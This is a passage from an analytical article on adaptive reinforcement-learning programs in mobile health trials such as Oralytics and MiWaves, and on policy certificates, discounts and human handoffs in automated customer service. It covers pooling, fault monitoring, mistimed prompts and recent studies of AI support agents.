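| Time | Recent brushing | Decisions with a prompt | Opened app the day before | Program's estimate | Could it be chance? |
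|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | no | prompt helps | unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | yes | prompt does not help | unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | no | prompt helps | likely |

Anyone who had followed only the program's estimates during the trial could have believed that it had learned something in all three contexts.

Every participant used the app, so the trial had no comparison group. The random prompts let researchers estimate whether a prompt helps, but not whether the learning program does better than a fixed schedule. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of health effects to a separate study.

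### One model for everyone

The program used a single model for all participants, an approach called *full pooling*. Two people with the same context had the same probability of a prompt, even if one had ignored every prompt so far. The program could respond to a difference between them only if the context included that difference, such as one of them brushing less. By the end of the trial, a participant's own 140 decisions made up less than 2% of the data that determined her prompts.

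The researchers chose full pooling because each person provides little data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the planning data came from 32 people who used an earlier version of the toothbrush and app for 28 days. In simulations before the trial, full pooling led to more brushing on average than a separate model for each person. After the trial, Trella and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simulation based on the 72 participants whose records had been saved correctly.

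| | Average brushing | Brushing at the 25th percentile of participants |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 69.72 seconds | 43.05 seconds |
| A separate model for each person | 69.38 seconds | 43.02 seconds |

Pooling added about a third of a second on average and made no detectable difference at the 25th percentile. The second result is mildly reassuring about people who brush little, but the shared model doesn't necessarily fit those people worst. For example, prompts may annoy someone who brushes for two minutes, while someone who hardly brushes may respond to them like everyone else. The published figures do not show how many participants would have done better with their own model.

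Two other trials pooled their data differently. HeartSteps sends people with high blood pressure up to five suggestions a day to walk or move. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), its program went into use in June 2019 and began with estimates from an earlier version of the study. MiWaves, a 2024 trial, sent messages to people aged 18 to 25 who wanted help using less cannabis. Its reward was engagement with the app, on the assumption that more engagement leads to less cannabis use.

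| | Oralytics | MiWaves | HeartSteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 | 122 | 45 |
| Days per participant | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Decisions per participant | 140 | 60 | up to 450 |
| Model | one for everyone | a shared part and an individual part | separate for 35 people, pooled for 10 |

The HeartSteps figures come from *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022), which also shows that there was much less data than the schedule suggests. People were often unavailable, and even the participant with the most data was available at only 164 of the 450 scheduled times. A separate model for each person can eventually suit someone unusual, but it has to learn from that person's limited records alone. Apparent differences between HeartSteps users could therefore be due to chance, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) introduced a resampling test to check for this, which Trella and colleagues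 later used.

MiWaves used a compromise called *partial pooling*. Each participant's parameters were the sum of a shared part and an individual deviation. The program treated a new participant like the average one at first, then moved away from the average as her data accumulated.

### Which faults raise an alert

Public funding rules in the United States require researchers to register such a trial, including any learning program it uses, in advance. The Oralytics registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, specifies that the probability of a prompt will rise if prompts seem to help and fall if they do not. The researchers wanted as few human changes as possible, because nobody could have repeated the trial if staff had changed the program whenever they disliked its choices. They prepared automatic responses to the failures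 they expected.

Each morning the program collected the latest brushing and app data, calculated every participant's context and decided on the day's prompts. If a step failed, the software applied a fallback and emailed the developers. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain that clinical staff also checked a dashboard every day for participants who were getting too many or too few prompts, and reported any they found to the developers. The developers then looked for the cause, fixed it and recorded which decisions it had affected.

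Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, sort problems into three levels of severity.

| Level | Examples in Oralytics | Response | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | a week with no prompts, or with a prompt at every decision; data not saved | developers act at once | 0 |
| Yellow | missing or malformed data; program unavailable; failed update | fallback applies, and developers repair the fault with less urgency | 15 |
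| Green | an undocumented repair; a fault in another part of the system | staff document it for the later analysis | not counted |

All 15 yellow reports led to a fallback. Each day of a continuing fault counts as a new report, and the last column adds up the participants affected on each day.

| Fault | What replaced the normal procedure | Reports | Participants affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program unavailable | the latest schedule stored on the phone | 4 | 94 |
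| Program could not read its own database | a prompt with probability 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| App data missing or malformed | the program left those data out of its updates | 8 | 8 |

Altogether, faults affected about 2% of participants' days in the trial. The two worst were in November 2023 and January 2024, when the program went down for two days each time while 23 or 24 people were using the app. They still received prompts because, on each morning that it was running, the program sent each participant's app a schedule for the rest of her 70 days. The schedule used her current context for that day and a guess at her context for the next two weeks. After that, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.

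This backup also affected people when nothing was broken. The phone fetched a new schedule only when the participant opened the app, so someone who had not opened it for ten days got prompts based on what the program had learned up to ten days earlier. After two weeks, a coin toss determined whether she got each prompt. The people who engaged least with the app, whom the prompts were meant to bring back, therefore benefited least from what the program learned.

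Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled, a problem that had raised no automatic alert. The learning program was working correctly, but the software that passed its decisions to the phones had not waited long enough to receive them and had sent some people blank schedules. The developers fixed this the next business day. They recorded it as a green problem because the fault lay outside the learning program, although it had the same effect on participants as a program that never sent prompts.

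MiWaves had more detailed automatic checks, which its developers based partly on the experience with Oralytics. Its red alerts all concerned a computer running short of memory. After this crashed the system twice, the developers added an automatic warning, which later prompted them to add memory before another crash. Twice the program could not choose actions, and a total of 37 participants had theirs chosen by coin toss.

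On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed several fraudulent participants but did not update the learning program's list, so the program gave one participant the decision meant for another. The developers corrected the error within a day, and little harm was possible because the program was only deciding whether to send a message. If the app had been choosing insulin doses, the same error could have been fatal, and so could choosing a dose by coin toss as a fallback. A trial of a risky treatment would need a fallback that is safe for each patient, such as the standard dose or a call to a doctor.

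### A broken feed and a weak policy

The software can detect missing data immediately and with certainty. A policy that does not suit a participant still produces complete, correctly formatted data, and only a comparison of many outcomes can reveal the problem. Trella and colleagues restrict yellow alerts to technical failures, which excludes poor starting values, changes in the population and inefficient learning, the problems most likely to hurt an unusual participant. They noted in earlier work that researchers can validate a program of this kind only after the trial has ended.

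The limits on the number of prompts come closest to a check on the policy, but they measure only how often it acts, not whether its actions help. Chance alone can also trigger them. MiWaves was supposed to raise an alert if a participant received messages at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the decisions in a week. If every participant had a constant 50% chance of a message, about six such weeks would be expected among 122 people over four weeks. The trial reported none, so it is unclear how sensitive the check was.

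Some technical faults especially affect unusual participants. In MiWaves, when a participant traveled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the system skipped her scheduled tasks and the program received no data. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the developers postponed the repair and left those decisions out of the updates. That was reasonable for the trial as a whole, but a participant who traveled every week would have lost far more than 3% of her data. An overall error rate can hide large losses for one person, as an average optimality gap can.

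### Prompts that came after brushing

Every component of Oralytics worked as designed, but the app often prompted participants after they had already brushed, a problem none of its alerts could detect. Participants reported their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app used those times to schedule its prompts for all 70 days. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) compared the reported times with the toothbrush records of 69 participants. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods in which someone both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first.

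The share of late prompts varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Some people brushed close to the time they had reported. Others drifted away from it over the weeks, brushed hours before it from the start, or had no regular time.

A shared model cannot adapt to this difference, because the context does not include when the participant usually brushes. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing if it arrives before the participant brushes and nothing if it arrives late. A prompt then adds 9 seconds on average for someone whose prompts are late 10% of the time, and 1 second for someone whose prompts are late 90% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the model estimates about 5 seconds for everyone. It keeps sending the second group prompts that usually arrive too late, and it undervalues prompts for the first group.

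Staff could easily have detected this weakness during the trial without estimating any effects. The average participant had about 26 periods with both a prompt and brushing, so about ten would have occurred in the first four weeks. If nine of those ten prompts had come after brushing, staff could have asked the participant for a better time. The brushing data usually arrived by the next day, so staff would have had the information needed for such an alert, but the researchers would have had to include the alert in the registered plan.

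The follow-up trial has a program that learns the timing. It predicts when each participant will brush and sends the prompt at

$$I = \hat\mu - \alpha\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted time, $\hat\sigma$ the uncertainty of the prediction and $\alpha$ a constant chosen from the earlier data. The less certain the program is, the earlier it sends the prompt. Whether to send one at all is now a coin toss with probability 0.5, so the trial learns when to send prompts but no longer to whom. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives a planned enrollment of 230 people and a completion date of September 2027.

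Among the first 20 participants to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the periods in which they brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times they had reported. The gain was similar when Gullapalli and colleagues applied the method to records from the first trial. But the learned times were worse than the reported ones for one participant with a very irregular routine, whose records they show in detail. The system did not respond to uncertainty about when she would brush by asking her or by keeping the reported time.

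Gullapalli and colleagues found no consistent connection between a participant's age, gender, race or ethnicity and how much they gained, though with 69 people they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that the participants whom the system serves badly may be hard to recognize in advance, since what makes them unusual is a pattern that appears only after weeks of brushing. Even then, there is little data on each person. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), which tested a similar rule on the first trial, had an average of only 53 usable brushing times per participant.

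The first trial also excluded people who lacked a smartphone or home Wi-Fi, were not fluent in English, or had a living situation too erratic for regular data collection. Those with erratic living situations probably had the routines that would have been hardest for the system to predict, and the results provide no direct evidence about them.

MiWaves mostly avoids the timing problem because it sends its messages when the participant completes a check-in or when the time for it runs out. Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *It felt more real*, report that participants generally liked the timing and frequency of the messages. A few participants may still have found the messages useless.

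### What a bound for each participant would require

The published accounts of Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps describe no certificate or other guaranteed bound on how well the program would serve a particular participant. The programs calculate the uncertainty in their estimates but use it only to choose the probability or time of a prompt.

Oralytics collected too little data from each participant to give a useful bound. Participants brushed in 56% of the half-day periods, and the average over all periods was about 70 seconds, so most results were either zero or around two minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about 60 seconds. The average participant had 48 periods with a prompt and 92 without. An ordinary 95% interval for the effect of a prompt on that person's brushing time would therefore be about ±21 seconds at the end of the trial, and wider earlier. If prompts add 5 seconds,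 it would take more than three years of data from one person to distinguish this effect from zero.

Data from all participants narrow the interval for the average effect to about ±2.5 seconds. The interval behind a certificate is much wider. Even after the trial's 3,319 prompts, the width formula of Dann and colleagues gives a certificate of more than 70 seconds for a prompt in a typical context, which is longer than participants brushed on average. The calculation uses five features, a regularizer of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05.

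Pooled data would not be enough even with a much more precise formula, because people respond differently. Suppose a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds across participants in the same context. Prompts would then reduce brushing for about 31% of them. With data from a million participants, the program would estimate the average almost exactly, but its narrow interval around 5 seconds would exclude nearly every participant's own effect.

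A bound for each participant therefore needs an individual part in the model, as in MiWaves. If the program knew the average effect and how much effects vary between people, the 95% interval for a participant's own effect would be ±20 seconds before she started and about ±14 seconds after 70 days. Her data alone would give ±21 seconds, and the narrower interval comes from assuming that she is probably similar to other people. For a participant whose true effect is a loss of 20 seconds, the expected estimate after 70 days would be a loss of only about 7 seconds, because the model pulls her estimate toward the average. If the assumptions hold, these intervals contain the true effect for 95% of participants, but unusual people would be overrepresented in the remaining 5%.

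The program that generates the data also changes its behavior in response to earlier results, which can make ordinary intervals wrong. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviewed 36 studies of this problem. In 23 of them the researchers adjusted the final analysis, in 12 they relied on properties of the design, and in only one they used a conventional analysis without adjustment. A certificate would have to remain valid throughout the trial, which is harder to achieve than a single correct analysis at the end.

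Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, which made such analyses easier because the trial continued to collect data on both actions from everyone. But the lower limit also means the program cannot stop sending prompts to someone they harm. If each prompt shortens her brushing by 5 seconds, she loses at least 1 second per decision on average, however much the program learns about her. A valid certificate could never fall below that amount unless staff were allowed to turn the prompts off.

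## Customer service, with a transfer to a person or a lower price

A company whose program cannot guarantee good service to a caller can transfer her to a member of staff, or let the program continue and charge her less. Dann and colleagues suggest the lower price for automated customer service. Its technical advantage is that the program's policy still runs, so the certificates remain valid. They leave the threshold and the size of the discount to the company, and these choices largely determine whether the company or the caller bears the loss when the program is uncertain.

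### What a discount pays for

Suppose a support line charges $10 a call and a solution is worth $10 to the caller. The reward is 1 if the program solves her problem and 0 if it doesn't, so an optimality gap of 0.2 costs her $2 on average. The company takes $2 off the price whenever the certificate is above 0.2.

In the simulated bandit test, the gap was above 0.2 in just over 42% of the cases with a certificate above 0.2. At that rate, about 42 of every 100 customers given a discount would have a gap above the limit, and 58 would not. The 100 discounts would cost the company $200, of which $116 would go to the 58 customers whose service was within the limit.

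The flat $2 discount is also too small for the other 42 customers, who each have a gap above 0.2 and so lose more than $2. The company could instead set each customer's discount at $10 times the certificate. If the certificates are valid, this covers every flagged customer's expected loss, but it can cost the company far more.

| Certificate | Actual gap | Customer's expected loss | Flat discount | Proportional discount |
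|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | $0 | $2 | $3 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | $2.50 | $2 | $3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | $1 | $2 | $9 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | $7 | $2 | $9 |

The company knows only the certificate, so it cannot treat the customers with the same certificate differently.

A cumulative IPOC bound limits the total cost of both rules. If the certificates for the first $T$ calls add up to at most $F(T)$, the proportional discounts add up to at most $10F(T)$ dollars. The flat rule has the same limit, because at most $F(T)/0.2$ certificates can exceed 0.2 and each of those leads to a $2 discount. Since $F(T)$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the average discount per call tends to zero. The theorem's constants make the bound too large to use for budgeting, but a company could use the certificates from its own records to forecast the cost.

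### Customers who pay less every time

The average can fall while callers with unusual problems keep getting the discount. By the width formula, a certificate in the simulated bandit falls to 0.2 after the program has taken the same action for about 3,100 customers with the same context. Reaching that number takes less than a week for a problem that 500 people call about each day, but about 620 days for one that five people call about each day.

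Each kind of problem costs the company about $6,200 in discounts before the certificates fall below the limit. Someone with the common problem gets at most one discount, while someone with the rare problem who calls once a month gets about 20, or $40 in all. If the program has always chosen the best action for her, she gains $40. If her average gap is 0.3, she has lost $60 in value and is $20 worse off, even though the company gave her a discount each time.

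The customer might well prefer a solution to a discount. A permanent discount can turn into a cheaper, inferior service for people with unusual needs, and the company has little reason to improve it if they keep paying. But the discount also gives the company a reason to learn about these customers, since better data would let it charge them the full price. Which effect is stronger depends on how many such customers there are. With five calls a day, the company would save at most $10 a day by learning more, which is too little to pay for an engineer.

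Customers might also learn to get $2 off by making their problems sound unusual, if the program takes the context from what they say. The company would lose money, and the program would learn from false contexts. A discount is safer when the context comes from records that the customer can't change, such as the age of her account.

### A company that sets its own limit

The company has a reason to raise the threshold. Each customer whose certificate lies between the old threshold and the new one pays $2 more, and she cannot know that she would have had a discount under the old one.

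A less visible way to save money is to remove features. In the clinic with 900 common patients and 9 rare ones on each treatment, the rare patients had a certificate of 1. If the same numbers were customers, and the company deleted the feature that distinguishes the two groups, the program would have one feature and 909 customers on each action. The certificate would be

$$2\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln 100+\tfrac14\ln 910}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{910}} \approx 0.199$$

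for everyone, just below the limit. Nobody would get a discount, although the program would know no more about the rare customers than before. Their certificates could now be invalid, because the model assumes that both groups respond alike. Changing the failure probability has much less effect. With the feature in place, raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 would narrow the intervals by only about 8%.

An auditor can recompute a certificate from the logged contexts, actions and rewards, so she could enforce a discount rule if the company had to fix the threshold, features and failure probability in advance. She would also have to judge whether the features separate groups that respond differently, because the formula does not test this.

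A proportional discount makes the company pay for its own experiments. In the earlier example with two actions, each late retry of the worse action had a certificate above 0.80, so each would cost the company more than $8. The company might then experiment less, which would protect the current caller but could leave later callers with a worse policy.

### Payments to people who choose for themselves

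Bandit researchers studied payments before policy certificates existed, mostly as a way to influence decisions. In *Incentivizing exploration* (2014), Frazier and colleagues consider a principal, such as a funding agency, that wants people to explore but cannot choose for them. Each person picks the option with the highest expected reward for herself. To get her to try another, the principal has to pay her at least the difference in expected reward.

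Their main result describes how much exploration such payments can buy. Suppose the principal wants to guarantee a share $\rho$ of the total reward that it could earn by making every choice itself, and is willing to spend a share $b$ of that total. Each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. Apart from the exact boundary, the guarantee is possible for every problem only if

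$$\sqrt b+\sqrt{1-\rho} \ge \sqrt\gamma .$$

For $\gamma$ close to 1, guaranteeing 75% of the total requires a budget of about 25% of that total, and guaranteeing 90% requires about 47%. These are worst-case budgets, and many problems need less.

This payment differs from a discount for uncertain quality in both purpose and amount. The table below compares the two for three callers, again assuming that a solution is worth $10.

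| Caller | Estimated success of the chosen action and the alternative | Certificate | Payment needed if she could choose | Proportional discount above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, program uses the better action | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.05 | $0 | $0 |
| Familiar, program retries the worse action | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.83 | $4 | $8.30 |
| Rare, program has almost no data | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | $0 | $10 |

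The rare caller would accept the program's choice without payment, because neither action looks better to her. She still gets the largest discount, because the program cannot rule out a large loss. A caller on a support line usually does not choose the action, so the company can experiment on her without paying. The discount compensates her for a risk she had no chance to refuse.

*Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) extends the model to people who value the same payment differently. A $2 discount may satisfy one caller but seem trivial to another who has lost an hour of work.

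*Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap* (2021) proves that when rewards are linear in known features, total payments must grow at least as fast as $\log T$ for the principal to keep identifying the best option reliably. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) studies a planner that makes no payments and only recommends actions. The planner must choose recommendations that people who care only about their own reward have reason to follow.

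*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) uses payments to make decisions fairer on platforms where, for example, lenders choose borrowers or hosts choose guests. It defines a decision as fair if nobody is less likely to be chosen than someone with a lower expected reward. A lender who trusts the current estimates can easily violate this. Suppose the estimates are 0.60 for an applicant from a familiar group and 0.55 for one from a group with few past loans. If there are too few data to show who is better, the platform can toss a coin and, if the second applicant wins, pay the lender 0.05 to choose her.

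Kannan and colleagues show that a platform with all of the lender's data can keep every decision fair, with high probability, at a total cost of order $d\sqrt{k^3T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of groups and $T$ the number of decisions. With ten features, three groups and a million decisions, this is about 0.05 per decision, ignoring constant factors as well. But if a regulator observes only which group each chosen applicant belongs to, then in the linear contextual case either the number of unfair decisions or the total payment must grow in proportion to $T$.

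This scheme pays the lender. The applicant gets a fair chance of a loan but no compensation if the lender turns her down. By contrast, a company that gives discounts to customers whose cases are uncertain compensates the people affected but does not change the decision.

### When a call should go to a person

A discount moves money from the company to the caller without solving her problem. A transfer to a person can solve it but takes staff time. If a solution is worth $10 to the caller and a transfer costs $5 in staff time, the transfer is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a solution from 0.2 to 0.9, an expected gain of $7, but not when it raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, an expected gain of $3.

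The discount rule can distort the choice between a transfer and a discount. A company that can settle any case with a flat $2 discount has no financial reason to spend $5 on an agent, even when the agent would add $7 of value. Under the proportional rule, the company saves money by transferring every caller with a certificate above 0.5, including callers the agent cannot help.

Long before certificates, companies tried to predict which calls needed a person. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 calls from early trials of AT&T's "How May I Help You", which let callers state their request in their own words. Human agents listened in and took over when they saw a problem. About a third of the calls were problematic, meaning that an agent took over, the caller hung up or the system carried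 out the wrong task.

The program learned if-then rules from data such as the length of the caller's answer and the system's confidence in its interpretation of that answer. After one exchange, the program was hardly more accurate than predicting success for every call, which would have been right 67.1% of the time. After two exchanges, it classified 79.2% of calls correctly, or 80.3% with a more general set of features.

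In the 79.2% version, the program would flag about 205 of every 1,000 calls, of which 163 would be problematic. It would miss another 167 problematic calls. Certificates do almost the opposite, missing few cases but giving many false alarms, although they concern the optimality gap and not whether a call fails.

The program flagged only 31% of the calls in which the system carried out the wrong task, compared with 64% of those that ended in a hang-up and 59% of those that an agent took over. A caller who asked for her bill and got a phone connection had answered every question, so her call looked normal.

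Later researchers had models make the prediction throughout the conversation. *Time to Transfer* (2020) describes one that looks for signs of failure, including the customer's negative emotions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a newer system that directs customers in distress to the right help. It reports that, in tests, more than 90% of the system's transfers were necessary (precision) and the system made more than 90% of the necessary transfers (recall).

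### Measured results from 2026

The best recent evidence comes from systems that, unlike a contextual bandit, do not explore with live customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on 4,270 past conversations to handle questions about a company's referral program. At each turn, the model can look up records and rules, then answer, ask for clarification, pass the customer to staff or end the topic. The reward was higher when the evidence the model had retrieved supported its claims and when it covered the verifiable parts of what a human operator had said.

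In an eight-day randomized test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, 80.8% of conversations with the system closed without staff, compared with 63.3% with the company's scripted bot. Staff time per customer was 30.4% lower. A closed conversation may still leave the problem unsolved, but repeat contacts within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%.

We can learn little about unusual customers from these averages. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, or about five. If a group makes up 1% of customers, about seven of those segments would come from it. All five errors could have been in that group without changing the overall rate.

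Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, built a system that decides whether to transfer control to a human operator at each important step, such as sending a message. One model proposes an action, and another, the critic, estimates whether an operator would approve it. If the critic's score is below a threshold, an operator takes over, and the system can later continue from where the operator left off.

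The program completed 45% of sessions alone. Operators spent 139 seconds per customer, down from 227 when staff worked without the program, with no significant change in how correctly the company resolved cases. The company sets the threshold so that operators would accept, for example, 90% of the actions that the critic approves. If a session has five of these actions and the errors are independent, operators would accept all five 59% of the time. The true error rate is probably lower than the rejection rate, because 37% of the analyzed rejections concerned operators' preferences or optional steps.

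The critic's score is an estimate, and the 90% target is an average over many actions, so the system may fall short of it for unusual customers. But the system deals well with the loss of data that takeovers can cause. When monitoring reveals a problem with one type of request, the company turns off automation for that type. The program then only suggests actions, and the operators' corrections become new training data.

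A contextual bandit could learn from live results which cases to transfer. Wu and colleagues' version estimates each agent's chance of success from the context and updates only the estimate for the agent who took the case. They did not design it for conversations that can be transferred partway through.

In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) model that decision as an MDP with known probabilities. After each failed attempt, a front-line agent can try again or transfer the customer, with or without an introduction. The best choice depends on which attempt has just failed, how many customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. In their survey, customers preferred an introduction even if it meant a longer wait. The results are numerical examples, so they show what a company should consider but not how much it would gain.

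What a company counts as a transfer also matters. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomized test of a conversational assistant in which the share of responses that offered a transfer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the share of actual transfers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A company that counted only offers would have wrongly concluded that far fewer customers needed staff.

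### Too late to help

A transfer to a person works much better before the customer is upset. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a randomized experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao. Some workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, while the others handled every chat themselves. Software transferred a chat to the supervising worker if the request was too difficult for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated, and the worker could also step in unprompted.

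For each of the 11,069 chats that the AI had started, the researchers found a similar chat that a worker had handled from the beginning. Ratings are on a five-point scale.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back about the same issue | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software transferred a difficult request | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software transferred a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
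| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

Frustrated customers reached a worker late in the chat, and the workers wrote them fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest the workers saw little chance of saving the conversation. The comparison probably overstates the harm from late transfers, because customers who get frustrated with the AI may be harder to please from the start, and the matching cannot fully correct for that. Workers also received no quality bonus for this type of chat, so they had less reason to make an effort than in other chats.

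An optimality certificate has the advantage of being available before the first message, but it cannot reflect a misunderstanding that arises later unless the program treats the misunderstanding as a new state and recalculates the remaining uncertainty. The company also has to decide what the reward measures. When the AI finished alone, customers came back no more often than after a chat with a worker, but they gave much lower ratings. If the reward measures solved problems, the certificate could be small even when customers are unhappy with the service.

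A customer may also realize that she needs a person before the program detects it. European Union Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, gives consumers a right to human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. Because it applies when the consumer requests it, a company cannot avoid it by raising the program's threshold for a transfer.

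### Money before and after a loss

Companies more often compensate customers after something has gone wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The case did not involve a bandit, but it shows that a claim after harm requires evidence and a measurable loss. The passenger could show what the chatbot had told him, and his loss was the difference between two fares.

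A caller who received a mediocre answer usually has no such evidence, because she doesn't know what a better policy would have done. She can receive a discount in advance without having to complain, but the company also gives it to many customers who lost nothing. A company could give a small discount for uncertainty and still owe full compensation for a loss that the customer can prove. Accepting the discount should not waive that compensation, since a caller who accepts $2 off cannot know whether she is giving up a claim worth hundreds.

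Money can make up for most badly handled customer service calls because the loss is small, has a price and is often reversible. The caller can try again tomorrow, and a $10 refund returns everything she paid. A patient who has a stroke after the wrong dose of warfarin cannot get her earlier health back, and a refund for the tablets would not compensate her. Discounting uncertain treatment would also attract the patients who could least afford to refuse it. If a clinician could make a better decision, the clinic should bring one in. If nobody could, the patient still needs to know about the uncertainty before she agrees to the treatment.

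Some calls are like the treatments in this respect. A bank customer who reports a fraud in progress may lose her savings while the program tries an unfamiliar response, and a cheaper call would not help her. For such calls, the company should reserve staff in advance and transfer the customer as soon as the program identifies the subject, even if the certificate is small.
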